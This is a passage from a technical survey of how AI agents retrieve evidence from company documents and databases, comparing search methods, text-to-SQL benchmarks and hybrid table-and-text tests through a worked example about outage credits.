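Many company questions contain conditions that a plain search ignores, such as "only from last year". Databricks' *Instructed Retriever* gives a model the user's instructions and a description of the available fields, and the model writes several queries with exact filters, such as a date after 1 November 2024. On 198 shopping queries with such conditions, recall was 35% to 50% higher than when the user's question was used directly as the search query.

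An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 did over 30% better with this retriever than with plain RAG as its search tool, and finished 8% faster on average. The model was the same in both cases, so the comparison is a fair test of the effect of better search. However, Databricks publishes only relative gains, and a 30% gain could mean a rise from 20 to 26 or from 60 to 78.

Two later versions aim to reduce waiting time. Databricks' *3x Faster Search* describes a model that runs many queries at once instead of one after another. *Adaptive Instructed-Retriever* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model trained with a penalty for each extra search step, so that it takes another step only when that is likely to help. This model averaged 5.8 seconds, less than half the time of Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, with similar quality on seven tests.

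One of Databricks' examples resembles the outage question. When asked which customers use or have considered a certain piece of software, its retriever had a recall@10 of 0.75, against 0.62 for Luna and 0.50 for Sonnet 5. Databricks chose this example to show the retriever at its best, but its top ten results still missed a quarter of the relevant evidence.

### Alternatives to a search index

An agent can also work without a search index. It can read the files with ordinary file tools, or the company can put all the documents into the model's context or train the model on them. The table compares these approaches with ranked search.

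| Route | Cost | New and changed files | Access rules | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked search in a loop | 101,000 tokens per question on 512,000 documents | Available once indexed | The search engine can filter by user | 69.4 on that archive |
| File tools | 895,000 tokens per question on the same archive | Available at once | The agent needs the user's own file permissions | 36.9 on that archive, 87.1 on 1,144 documents |
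| Everything in the context | The model rereads everything for each question | Available at the next question | Software must remove forbidden files first | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 77 with one product's material, 42 when searching it |
| Trained into the weights | A training run for each update | Missing until the next run | All users share the same weights | About 63% on public SAP questions from memory, 81% with retrieval |

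File tools look much better in smaller collections. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a command shell in place of vector search to answer 830 web research questions from about 100,000 documents. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.0%, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The shell agent also ran in Claude Code, a more capable program than the one used for the vector search agent, so the gain isn't all due to the tools.

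The shell agent didn't win by finding more documents. It answered 176 questions that the vector agent got wrong, though the vector agent had found every gold document for 59 of them and none for only 34. On 100 of the questions, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the shell agent found 28% of the gold documents and answered 73% of the questions correctly, while the vector agent found 57% and answered 45%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the finer control a shell gives, which lets the agent check an exact phrase or read only the lines around a match. That works when one good document leads to the answer, but an agent that sees 28% of the evidence would fail to total outage credits, which requires every contract.

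The advantage also shrinks as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the number of tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. In the Redwood archive, keyword search overtook the file agent at a much smaller size, about 10 million tokens or 8,000 documents. The models and questions differ, so neither number is a general rule, but the file agent's advantage shrank with size in both experiments.

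File names and folder structure matter as well. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents needed 3 to 6 search turns when all the files sat in one folder with descriptive names, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names in a deep tree of folders. Agents keep no memory of the layout between sessions, and 42% of their folder listings repeated one from an earlier session. Shared drives with file names like "final_v2_new" are probably somewhere in between.

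How the agent receives its results can matter as much as the search method. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared vector search with grep, a tool that finds text matching a pattern, on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the results went straight into the conversation, grep scored higher with all ten combinations of model and agent program. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, vector search scored higher with five of the ten. GPT-5.4's score with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search itself was the same. One of the programs also gave the agent 15 vector search results before it started, so its grep scores benefited from those results too.

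Putting everything into the context works only for small collections. The Redwood archive contains 601 million tokens, so a one-million-token window would hold about a six-hundredth of it. Even the archive's 1,144-document version, at 1.7 million tokens, wouldn't fit. More text can also make answers worse, as in the bank test, and KARL's scores dropped sharply when each search returned 40 documents instead of 20.

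A long context is more useful once the material has been narrowed, as in the HERB results for Gemini in the table. But a person or an earlier step has to pick the right product first.

Training documents into the weights is the hardest approach to justify for company facts. Suresh and colleagues point out that companies often can't export their private files for training, which also makes the idea hard to test in public. The figures in the table come from the public SAP tasks of Sriram and colleagues, and the comparison is only a rough guide because training a model specifically on SAP's documentation might do better. A fact in the weights also has no source to check, and no setting can show a salary to one employee and hide it from another. KARL avoids most of these problems because it trains the model how to search and leaves the facts in the documents.

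### Whether a stronger model removes the limit

If the persistence reading is right, a better model will still struggle with the same search tools. In *Semantic Network Management*, Martins, Kumar and colleagues (2026), mostly at Ericsson, gave two models 72 tasks on the records of an invented 5G mobile network. One such task is working out which customers an alarm affects, which is hard because the alarm system and the inventory use different names for the same radio cell and nothing in the data links the two names.

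The models accessed the records in two ways. Through the separate interfaces, which follow telecoms industry standards, the models had to work out which names matched. Through a linked graph, they got the same records with the names already matched by rules the researchers wrote. The table shows the results for the larger of two networks, which has 2,720 radio cells.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
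| Found the evidence, separate interfaces | 31% | 99% |
| Solved the task, separate interfaces | 18% | 78% |
| Found the evidence, linked graph | 44% | 100% |
| Solved the task, linked graph | 30% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 often filtered a list by a name that the list didn't use, got an empty result and concluded that the alarm affected no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made this mistake. With the same interfaces, it found the evidence in a share of tasks more than three times as large, which is strong evidence against the persistence reading for this kind of gathering.

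But the stronger model still failed 22% of the tasks through the separate interfaces, and all of those failures disappeared when the links were in the data. Martins and colleagues counted evidence as found if every item in the right answer appeared somewhere in the results, even in a list of all the company's customers, so 99% is a generous figure. About a fifth of the tasks ended in a wrong answer although the right items had appeared. Typically, a faulty cell carried two nationwide services, and the agent noticed only one, so it missed the customer who used only the other. This is still a failure to gather evidence, because gathering evidence includes following links between records.

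The result depended on the size of the network. On the smaller one, with 96 cells, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86% of the tasks through the separate interfaces and 88% through the graph. A stronger model may therefore still reach a limit, but with larger collections. However, the experiment tested only two models, and they differ greatly in ability.

The perfect score is a best case, because the same team generated the network and wrote the rules that link it. Graphs that a language model builds from documents have done much worse. In the Redwood archive at about 132,000 documents, the best such graph scored 41.0, while keyword search scored 55.2. Building that graph took 724 million tokens.

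Rules like those in the network test have to come from people who know the systems, because the published descriptions of the data weren't enough to work out any of the 12 missing links. A company has the same problem if one department stores customers under `buyer_id` and another under `customer_id`.

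## Tests on company databases

An agent that queries a database has to find the right tables, columns and identifiers rather than a passage of text. *Beyond Document Retrieval* illustrates this with a question about when Acme Corp's contract ends. A document search returns paragraphs that mention Acme and contracts, and the model reads the date in them. With a database, the agent has to discover that a table called `contracts` has a column for end dates, look up Acme's customer number, and write a query that uses both. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a query on the wrong column returns only a plausible date, while a wrong paragraph often contains a clue such as another company's name.

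Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. The model works from the schema, which lists a database's tables and columns. Most systems pick the relevant tables and columns before they write the query, using either the language model or a separate search over the schema, as *NIFT-SQL* (2026) describes.

### Two valid queries, two numbers

Suppose a manager asks, "How many active customers did we have in March?" The company has two tables that look like customer lists. The billing team keeps `billing_customers`, with contract dates, and the product team keeps `app_customers`, with each customer's logins per month. Here are both tables for a company with five customers.

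| Customer | Contract began | Contract ended | Logins in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | January 2025 | | 14 |
| Birch | June 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 3 |
| Cedar | September 2025 | | 0 |
| Elm | November 2024 | | 0 |
| Fir | (free trial) | | 9 |

If "active" means having a contract at some point in March, this query is right, and it returns 4:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM billing_customers
WHERE start_date <= '2026-03-31'
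  AND (end_date IS NULL OR end_date >= '2026-03-01');
```

If "active" means having logged in, this one is right, and it returns 3:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM app_customers
WHERE month = '2026-03' AND logins > 0;
```

Counting the contracts still open on 31 March also gives 3, but those customers are Ash, Cedar and Elm, while the login query counts Ash, Birch and Fir. Two queries can therefore return the same number by accident. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) warns that such errors often produce plausible numbers, so a syntax check or one matching result is not enough to show that a query is correct.

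An agent can go wrong at every step between the question and the number.

| Step | In the example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Settle what the words mean | Define "active" | The manager meant something else |
| Choose the tables | `billing_customers` or `app_customers` | The agent picks a near-copy or an abandoned table |
| Match words to columns and values | "March" becomes `2026-03` | The table stores "Mar-26", so the query finds nothing |
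| Link the tables | Find the customers who appear in both | The teams write customer numbers differently, or one customer matches several rows and counts twice |
| Filter and calculate | Leave out contracts that ended before March | The agent ignores end dates and counts former customers |
| Run the query with the user's permissions | Count all regions | The user can see only one region, so the total is too low |
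| Report the result | "3 customers logged in" | The agent reports "3 active customers" without the definition |

Working out the meaning, choosing tables and matching columns mostly involve finding information, while filtering and calculating are computation. Linking tables involves both, because the agent has to find out which identifiers correspond before it can match them.

Questions from real companies leave more of these steps unstated than test questions do. In *Tursio Database Search*, Jain (2026) divided the length of each SQL query by the length of the question it answers. The ratio is around 1 in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL test, but reaches 55 in one part of BEAVER, a test built from private company databases, and 30 in the logs of Tursio, the database search company that Jain consulted for. These are the extremes, and part of any long query is only syntax, but when a ten-word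 question needs a 300-word query, the agent still has to supply most of the tables, joins and filters itself.

Checks between the steps can stop some wrong answers. *Beyond Document Retrieval* reports a small test of 21 invented questions with two agents that received the same interpretation of each question. One wrote a query and ran it. The other first checked permissions, identified the customer and validated the joins, and it stopped if something was missing. Both were right on 90% of the questions they chose to answer. But the agent without checks also gave eight confident wrong answers, mostly where it should have refused or asked, while the agent with checks gave none.

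### What a semantic layer adds and costs

A semantic layer defines terms in advance. It might define an active customer as one with a contract who logged in at least once that month. The answer is then 2 (Ash and Birch), which neither query returned. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, a semantic layer can also record synonyms and restrict which joins and filters a query may use.

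Some semantic layers are software that turns a named metric into SQL by fixed rules and returns an error if the metric doesn't exist. Others are documents that the model reads along with the schema. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested one such document on 99 questions about a retailer's 25 tables. Each model received the full schema and wrote one query per question, without seeing the result. In half the runs, the models also received about 2,200 tokens of definitions and conventions written by an analyst who knew the data.

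| Model | Schema only | With the document | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 43% |

The table of stock levels holds one count per product and store for every day. Models without the document often added up all the days, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. These models also lacked the information that "sales" meant online sales by default, and that "last quarter" should be counted back from 2009, when the data ends.

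The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer, and they deliberately included questions that depend on the dataset's conventions. Few companies have a document that covers their conventions so well. The document also made some answers worse. Opus answered 22 questions correctly only with it, and five only without it.

dbt Labs, another company with a semantic layer to sell, reached a similar conclusion with the software kind. According to *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, dbt's 2026 study measured 72.7% with the layer and 64.5% with direct text-to-SQL. The layer answered the questions its definitions covered but not the others. Rumiantsau and Fokeev add that the layer usually failed by refusing, while direct SQL failed with confident wrong numbers. A refusal is much less harmful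 to a manager who has no way to check the SQL.

A semantic layer takes continuing work, because people from different departments have to agree on each definition and someone has to update it whenever a table changes. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) identifies maintaining the layer's quality as the main remaining challenge.

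The retailer's document used about 90 tokens per table, so a warehouse with 10,000 tables would need about 900,000 tokens. An agent would have to search a layer that large, and finding the right definition would again be a retrieval problem.

### Tests with large schemas

XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is the best-known test with schemas of realistic size. Its 632 problems come from company uses of databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns, and some answers take over 100 lines of SQL. At publication, an agent solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider test. By June 2026, the agent in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* ranked third, with a score of 94.15%, on the 547 questions that run on the commercial data warehouse Snowflake.

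The software around the model accounts for much of the improvement. On XLANG Lab's public ranking, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 25.8 in one agent program, 38.4 in another and 61.4 in a third. A better model also helps. The agent program ReFoRCE scored 31.3 with o1-preview and 62.9 with o3.

Scores above 90% probably overstate how well these agents would do on a new database. XLANG Lab published the correct answers in December 2024, so developers can tune their systems to them, and the third-placed team warns about fitting a semantic layer too closely to the test. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) also cites an error rate of 62.8% in the annotations of the Snowflake questions. If that rate is right, an agent that scores 94% must be matching some faulty answers.

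Scores on BEAVER are far lower, though nobody seems to have published a result for a strong 2026 agent. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz et al., 2024) marks the tables, join keys, column meanings and domain knowledge that each question needs. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 9.0% of 300 of these questions correctly, up from 6.3% before the team improved the context given to the model. That system wrote one query per question and couldn't correct it after seeing the result, so an agent should do better.

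Finding every table a question needs is hard on BEAVER. In *FERN* (2026), a ranking model trained on other databases put 82.1% of the needed tables among its first 15 results on 121 real questions. Those results included every needed table for only 49.6% of the questions, because most questions need several. A query that lacks a needed table is very unlikely to be right, so a system that relied on one such search would answer at most about half of the questions correctly.

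Better table search does more to make queries run than to make them correct. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an Amazon system that learns from past queries how people use the tables. On 209 BEAVER questions, 95.7% of its queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% when a plain vector search chose the tables. But a model that compared the two systems' queries rated Amazon's better in 45.5% of cases and the plain system's better in 34.0%, which suggests that many of the queries that no longer failed were still poor.

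### The Data Agent Benchmark

Ma and colleagues, from Berkeley, the University of Washington and the data software company Hasura, wanted a test based on the difficulties that companies meet in practice. They interviewed six companies that were building data agents, one each in technology, finance, food services, online retail, software services and healthcare. Four difficulties recurred:

- A question needs several databases, often with different query languages.
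- Different databases write the same customer's or product's identifier differently.
- Facts sit in free-text columns, where a query can't easily filter them.
- The question requires specialist knowledge, such as adjusting share prices for stock splits before measuring volatility.

The companies' data is private, so the team gave public datasets the same flaws. In one dataset about books, they deleted the columns for language, publisher and publication date, and had GPT-4o write those facts into a free-text column. They changed the book numbers so that `bid_123` in one table matches `bref_123` in the other, then put the tables in different database systems. To list the English-language novels with a perfect average rating, an agent must find each book's language in the free text and match the book numbers across the two systems. In a dataset on government spending, the same amount might appear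 as 1500000, 1.5M or in words.

The current version of the benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets in four database systems. Over five attempts per question, GPT-5.5 averaged 57% correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. All three failed every attempt on the patents dataset, which has only two tables. Its dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents searched for them with text patterns that missed some forms.

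Scores have risen quickly on an earlier version of the benchmark, which has 54 questions and 12 datasets. The benchmark's reference agent scored 55.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, Torres and Mills's agent scored 94.7%, the highest of 40 entries. It first gets a learned map of which columns play the same role in different databases and which of them the question needs. Without the map, the same agent scored 84.1% with Claude Opus 5.

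The map therefore fixed about two-thirds of the remaining failures, good evidence that retrieval matters even for a strong model. However, the code is private, and Torres and Mills have an obvious interest in the result. The newer questions are also harder. Averaged by dataset, GPT-5.5's published scores are about 63% on the 12 original datasets and 45% on the five the team has added since.

### How much is finding and how much is computing

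Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort their three agents' wrong answers by cause. In 11% of these errors, the agent chose the wrong data, for example by looking for a book's language in the wrong column. In 31%, the plan was wrong, as when an agent averaged the books' average ratings although the question called for the average of all reviews. In the other 57%, the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly, for example by using a text pattern for "male" that also matched "female".

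The exact shares are uncertain. A person who checked 30 of the labels fully agreed with 20. GPT-5.4, as judge, attributed 44% of failures to execution and 42% to planning, but still only 13% to wrong data. hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which summarises a talk by Shankar, adds that agents often wrote a plan first and kept following it after the data contradicted it.

The test may have made it easy for the agents to choose the right data, because 15 of its 17 datasets have six tables or fewer. By comparison, OpenAI's internal data agent covers 70,000 datasets. The agents also received descriptions of the databases and hints about the damage, but removing both lowered scores by only 2 to 5 points. They scored 80% to 84% on the stock market dataset, which has 2,754 tables, but those tables probably all follow one pattern, and a company's tables seldom do.

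Whether an error counts as one of finding or computing also depends on the definitions used. When an agent misses a date in a text column, Ma and colleagues classify that as an execution error. In this report, it is a failure to gather evidence, because the date was in the database but never reached the calculation. The same applies when the agent fails to match customer numbers. This would explain how a map of the columns could fix so many failures when, under Ma and colleagues' classification, wrong data caused only 11% of them.

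*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) separately measures whether an agent can find the right databases among 11 to 166 candidates, work out how their results fit together, and run a correct query on each. For example, the agent might need to find the newest film in one database, then search for its title in a music database. The counts below are out of 815 tasks, with half points for some ambiguous ones.

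| Stage reached | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Found exactly the right databases | 482.5 | 489.5 |
| Also worked out how the results fit together | 282 | 269.5 |
| Also ran every query correctly | 94 | 87 |

Opus failed 721 tasks, and 46% of those failures began with the wrong set of databases. Fixing the search alone would raise its score much less than fixing the work that follows. Opus completed only 19.5% of the tasks for which it found the right databases, so if it had always found them and then done equally well, its overall score would have risen from 11.5% to 19.5%. If it had instead completed every task for which it did find them, its score would have risen to 59%.

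The models compute better than those figures suggest. The structure score requires an exact label for the type of task, and Luo and colleagues say that some low scores may come from questions that omit a condition needed for the answer. But the gap between 8 points and 48 is too wide for these flaws to reverse the order.

On company databases, retrieval does not seem to be the largest source of failures if it means only choosing the right tables and databases. Choosing the wrong ones causes roughly a tenth of the failures when there are few tables. It matters much more in a large warehouse, where a single search misses a needed table for half the questions. Missing definitions are a bigger problem, since supplying them fixed 35% to 43% of the failures in the retail test, where the models already had every table. If retrieval also includes finding those definitions and the links between records,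 it probably causes about as many failures as computation does. This estimate combines tests with different data and models, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction.

Sometimes the missing definition isn't in the company's data, because only the person asking knows which meaning they intend. DSABench has 105 questions that each have two possible meanings, which require different databases. Agents identified the right databases in 18% to 20% of cases when they couldn't ask for clarification, and in 58% to 61% when they could ask one question. For the manager's question about March, asking which kind of "active" they mean takes less work than any search.

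## Tests that need tables and documents together

An agent that writes perfect SQL still can't answer the outage question, because the promise of a credit is in the contracts while the amount depends on the billing table. Questions like this need both documents and tables, and a lot can go wrong when the agent carries a result from one to the other.

### The outage question, step by step

Suppose the reporting service failed for nine hours on 14 October. Two weeks later, the support manager asks which customers can claim a credit and how much the credits total. To keep the sums simple, assume every contract that promises a credit sets it at 10% of the monthly fee. An agent could answer in four steps.

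| Step | Source | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident report | Reads which service failed, and for how long | Reporting, nine hours |
| 2 | Customer table | Lists the customers who use reporting | 52 customers |
| 3 | Contracts | Looks up each customer's contract and reads the clause on credits | 33 customers with a credit |
| 4 | Billing table | Adds up those customers' monthly fees and takes 10% | $412,000 in fees, so $41,200 in credits |

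The company actually owes credits to 37 customers. The contract search missed four, who together pay $58,000 a month, so the correct total is $47,000 and the agent's figure of $41,200 is 12% too low. That figure looks normal because every query ran without an error, all 33 credits are correct, and 19 of the 52 customers could plausibly be owed nothing. Only 15 of them are owed nothing, but the agent's results don't distinguish them from the four it missed.

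Two of the missing customers signed their contracts under the name of a parent company that the customer table doesn't mention. The agent missed another because it left out a name when copying the 52 into its searches. The last customer's credit comes from an amendment signed in early October, but the search index dates from September. With this many contracts to find, even a search that rarely fails will probably miss one.

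### Four ways to put both kinds of data in one system

A company can convert each table row into a sentence, such as "Ash pays $4,000 a month on the premium plan", and index these sentences with its documents so that one search engine covers everything. This makes calculations unreliable, because a ranked search for the fees of 37 customers may return only the 20 best-matching sentences.

The opposite approach is to extract fields from the documents into tables. A model reads every contract once and fills in columns such as the credit rate and the shortest outage that qualifies for a credit. A single SQL query can then find all 37 customers and total their credits. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) explains that this can work because independently written documents often share attributes. CVs, for example, all give a name, an education and some previous jobs.

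Extraction loses any information that the schema has no field for. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* describes a system that structured a set of papers in advance and then failed to count those that apply to the legal domain, because its schema had no field for a paper's domain. Similarly, if a contracts table has no column for exceptions, the agent will credit customers for planned maintenance even when their contracts exclude it. Extraction can also misread values, and a rate wrongly recorded as 1% will look like any other value in the table.

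An agent can also extract the fields after it has seen the question. *ScalableRAG* (2026) instructs its agent to narrow the documents to the exact subset that matters, read a few to learn how the value appears in them, and then run a text pattern over every document in the subset. It forbids the agent to calculate a total from a sample or from search results alone. Its tools also label a partial result as a preview, which the agent must not count, and step 3 above lacked that label. The text pattern is the weak point, because contracts by different lawyers rarely phrase a credit in the same way.

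A third design is a graph whose nodes are customers, contracts, services and invoices and whose edges are the relations between them. The agent can go from the outage to the service, then to its customers and their contracts. If the links are right, it can find a customer's contract even when the contract uses a parent company's name. But someone has to create the links and keep them up to date, and on the Redwood archive the best graph that a language model built did worse than keyword search. A graph doesn't guarantee exact totals either. *NGDBench* (2026) tested three graph-based methods on text collections and traced their errors to the limited number of facts they pass to the model, which leads to missing records and wrong counts.

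The last option is to leave the data in place and let the agent choose at each step whether to query the tables with SQL or search the documents. Totals can be exact, the data is as current as each source, and existing access permissions still apply. But the links between tables and documents aren't prepared in advance, so for every question the agent has to work out which source to use first and how the records match, and it may do this differently each time. Most of the tests below use this design.

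### The same customer under different names

A person who knows the account would see that "Halden Freight" in the customer table and "HF Holdings" on a contract are the same customer, but an exact-match search would not connect them. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at PayPal, where one region appears as EU, EMEA, MEA or EUROPE depending on the table. The paper's system, COGNI, uses a list of more than 150 synonyms to rewrite each question before it searches. A list can handle regions and metrics, but one that covered thousands of customers, some of which merge or change their names, would need far more upkeep.

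Early tests did not require a system to find the table or the text. *HybridQA* (2020), the first set of questions that need both, uses Wikipedia tables with links to related passages. *Multi-Row, Multi-Span Distant Supervision For Table+Text Question* (2021) explains that every question comes with the right table and its linked passages. A customer's row in a company database has no such link to the customer's contract.

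D B, Kesarwani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic DAG-Orchestrated Planner Framework for Multi-Modal, Multi-Hop Question Answering*, made HybridQA more like a company's data by putting the tables in a database and the passages in a separate search index. They then had to add a shared document number to both so that a system could get from one to the other. With those numbers and the model LLaMA-3 70B, their planner, A.DOT, answered 71.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.2% for plain RAG. Neither result is strong evidence of how the systems would perform at a company without shared document numbers.

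### Deciding the order of the steps

The billing query in step 4 needs a list of customers from step 3, which needs the list from step 2. An agent that starts by searching the contracts for "credit" gets clauses from hundreds of customers who never used reporting.

A.DOT, which IBM is considering for one of its data products, writes the whole plan before it fetches anything. Each step uses one source and labels its result so that later steps can refer to it. In one example, the task is to find the birth year of an athlete whose event is identified only by its 70 competitors from 39 countries. The plan searches the text for the event, looks up the athlete in a table, and returns to the text for the birth year. Once the plan is written, software checks that it uses real columns and that no two steps wait for each other.

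The checks helped only when A.DOT could also repair the plan. On 500 questions, it scored 71.8% with both checks and repair, and 67.9% with neither. With checks alone it scored 60.0%, because a run ended when a check found a fault.

*WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether an agent knows which kind of source a question needs, which is part of planning. Its 1,151 tasks draw on documents, tables and a graph of which files feed into which others. One question might ask which files an inventory report draws on and what shipping cost in total. In the first condition, the agent had the tools for all three kinds of source and chose among them itself. In the second, it was also told which kinds the task needed. In the third, it was told this and could use only the tools for those kinds.

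| Model | Chooses for itself | Told the kinds of source | Told, and other tools removed | Needed evidence opened, third condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.7% | 58.6% | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | 65.7% | 70.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 78.8% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | 68.1% | 61.9% | 75.4% |

In the third condition, the agents picked the right kinds of source almost perfectly. Their routing score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary kinds, was between 98.7 and 99.8 out of 100. They still got a quarter to nearly half of the answers wrong. Choosing wrongly between documents and tables therefore explains few of these models' failures, except perhaps those of the weakest model.

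Much of what remained could still be a failure to gather evidence. The last column shows that even with the right kinds of source, the agents never opened between a fifth and a third of the specific files, tables and links they needed. Some agents may also have reached the limit of eight turns with their tools, though the median run used only four.

The three stronger models did about equally well on questions that needed only documents or only tables, but they differed widely on questions that needed several kinds of source. When the models had to choose which kinds to use, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.9% on these questions and GPT-5.5 scored 38.9%. Telling GPT-5.5 which kinds it needed raised its score to 48.2%, still far below Gemini's score without help.

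### Passing a result from one source to the next

Within one database, a join matches 52 customers to their invoices exactly. A join can't connect a database to a search engine, so the agent has to write the customers' names into its searches, and the longer the list, the more likely it is to leave one out. In A.DOT, software passes the list instead and sends only the document numbers that the next step needs.

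This is hard for models even when they have to carry only one value from one source to the other. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) contains 380 questions that combine a database with public web text. In some, the agent needs a database result before it can search the web, and in others it needs a fact from the web before it can write the database query. In the rest, called parallel, the agent can work on the two sources independently and compare the results at the end.

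*HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to write SQL and to search did not teach it to connect the two. The test used the 120 hardest of these questions and gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, eight attempts at each. Before training, at least one attempt was right for 30.8% of the questions. That share was 31.7% after training on successful SQL tasks, 15.8% after training on web searches, and 29.2% after training on both.

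They then built training tasks that can't be solved without passing a value between the database and the documents. In one type, the agent has to query the database for a name, then search for facts about that name. The facts are invented, so the model can't answer from memory. When the team first collected successful example runs from a stronger model, without such safeguards, 79.5% of the runs never made a substantial database query because the model already knew the answer.

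| Average share of attempts that were right | All questions | Web, then database | Database, then web | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% |
| After training on the connected tasks | 27.2% | 31.6% | 12.8% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.3% | 30.3% | 36.3% | 45.3% |

Training more than tripled the small model's average and took it slightly past Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions that start on the web. The model remained weak when it had to use a database result to search the web. The right answer appeared in the search results in 79 of those runs, but the model gave it in only 27% of those 79. On questions that start on the web, search still failed to find the value needed for the database query in 22% of runs.

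The outage question is harder in that the agent has to pass on 52 names. The searches may be easier, though, because a customer's name is a good search term, while the web questions are deliberately obscure.

### Exact totals from incomplete text

A.DOT made the same kind of mistake as the agent in the outage example. One question was how many games in a table came from a company that would become Vivendi Games in 2006. The answer is four, but the search returned passages for only three. The database correctly counted those three, and A.DOT answered three.

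*DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has 410 tasks that each require a table as the answer, and one missing row makes the answer wrong. The team started from questions with known SQL answers about financial and medical databases. They kept some of the tables as data files, rewrote others as long reports, and moved a few facts into videos. An agent may have to recover records from a 22-page PDF before it can add up a column.

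The best of six models, Grok 4.5, got 66.3% of the tasks right, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 64.6%. All six scored 10 to 20 points lower on tasks that needed a join, and 2 to 14 points lower on tasks whose evidence came in several formats.

But the agents rarely looked in the wrong place. Li and colleagues traced 136 of Grok's failures to their causes. Only three began with the wrong source, and another 21 came from misreading values or matching them wrongly. If all 24 count as failures to gather evidence, they make up 18% of the total. In 71 cases the agent wrote the final table incorrectly, usually with a column too many or too few after it had already worked out the right values. A manager would hardly mind an extra column, so the strict scoring makes the agents look worse than they are.

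The share of search failures is probably low because the collections are small. A typical task has 20 files, so an agent can open them all.

### Sources updated at different times

Each source in the outage question changes on its own schedule. Engineers may revise the outage's length in the incident report from nine hours to seven. If a customer moves to a cheaper plan on 20 October, the billing table may show the lower fee by the time the agent reads it, but the credit should be based on the fee on the day of the outage. An agent that combines the current version of every source can produce a total that was never correct.

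The tests so far in this section use fixed copies of their data, so they can't measure how well systems handle changing data. COGNI at PayPal faces part of this problem because it answers questions from a live data warehouse and slide decks, and stores its answers to reuse. A stored answer about the latest figures goes out of date. COGNI could also reuse the wrong answer, since two questions that differ only in the year can have nearly identical embeddings.

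COGNI therefore reuses an answer only if the metric, region, period and purpose of the question match and the answer hasn't expired. Rathore and colleagues tested this on 200 questions, 146 of which resembled a stored question but needed a different answer. COGNI never reused a wrong answer, whereas a system that compared only embeddings would have done so all 146 times. The researchers chose the questions to cause this error, so an embedding-only system would make it less often in ordinary use. The test also had no separate category for expired answers.

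These checks protect one stored answer at a time, so they don't help when an agent combines a September contract with an October invoice. COGNI avoids this by sending each question to either the warehouse or the slides. A small model trained to make this choice was correct on 93.8% of 563 test questions. Rathore and colleagues list questions that need both sources as an open problem, so COGNI couldn't answer the outage question.

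### RetailBridge

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, published in October 2026, combines several of these obstacles in one test. The paper comes from the South Korean university KAIST, the company Cluvion and the retailer GS Retail. Its benchmark, RetailBridge, uses records from a simulation in which language models play 16 sellers and 96 buyers of 200 real products. Five tables cover products, orders, and details of the sales pitches, reviews and customer inquiries. Three document collections hold the text of those pitches, reviews and inquiries. The eight sources contain about 50,000 rows and 43,000 documents.

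The 1,680 questions have three levels of depth. A level-1 question needs one lookup, such as the average review rating for the seller Robert A. A level-2 question replaces the name with a description, so the agent must first identify Robert A. as the seller who presented a certain pack of mixed vegetables on a broadcast. Level 3 adds another such step. Sometimes the description refers to a whole set, as when a question asks for the total revenue from all of a seller's top-rated products.

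A GS Retail expert with more than ten years in retail reviewed 120 of the questions and judged that analysts would ask 90% of them. The figure was 82.5% at level 3, the deepest level, so a few of those questions are somewhat artificial.

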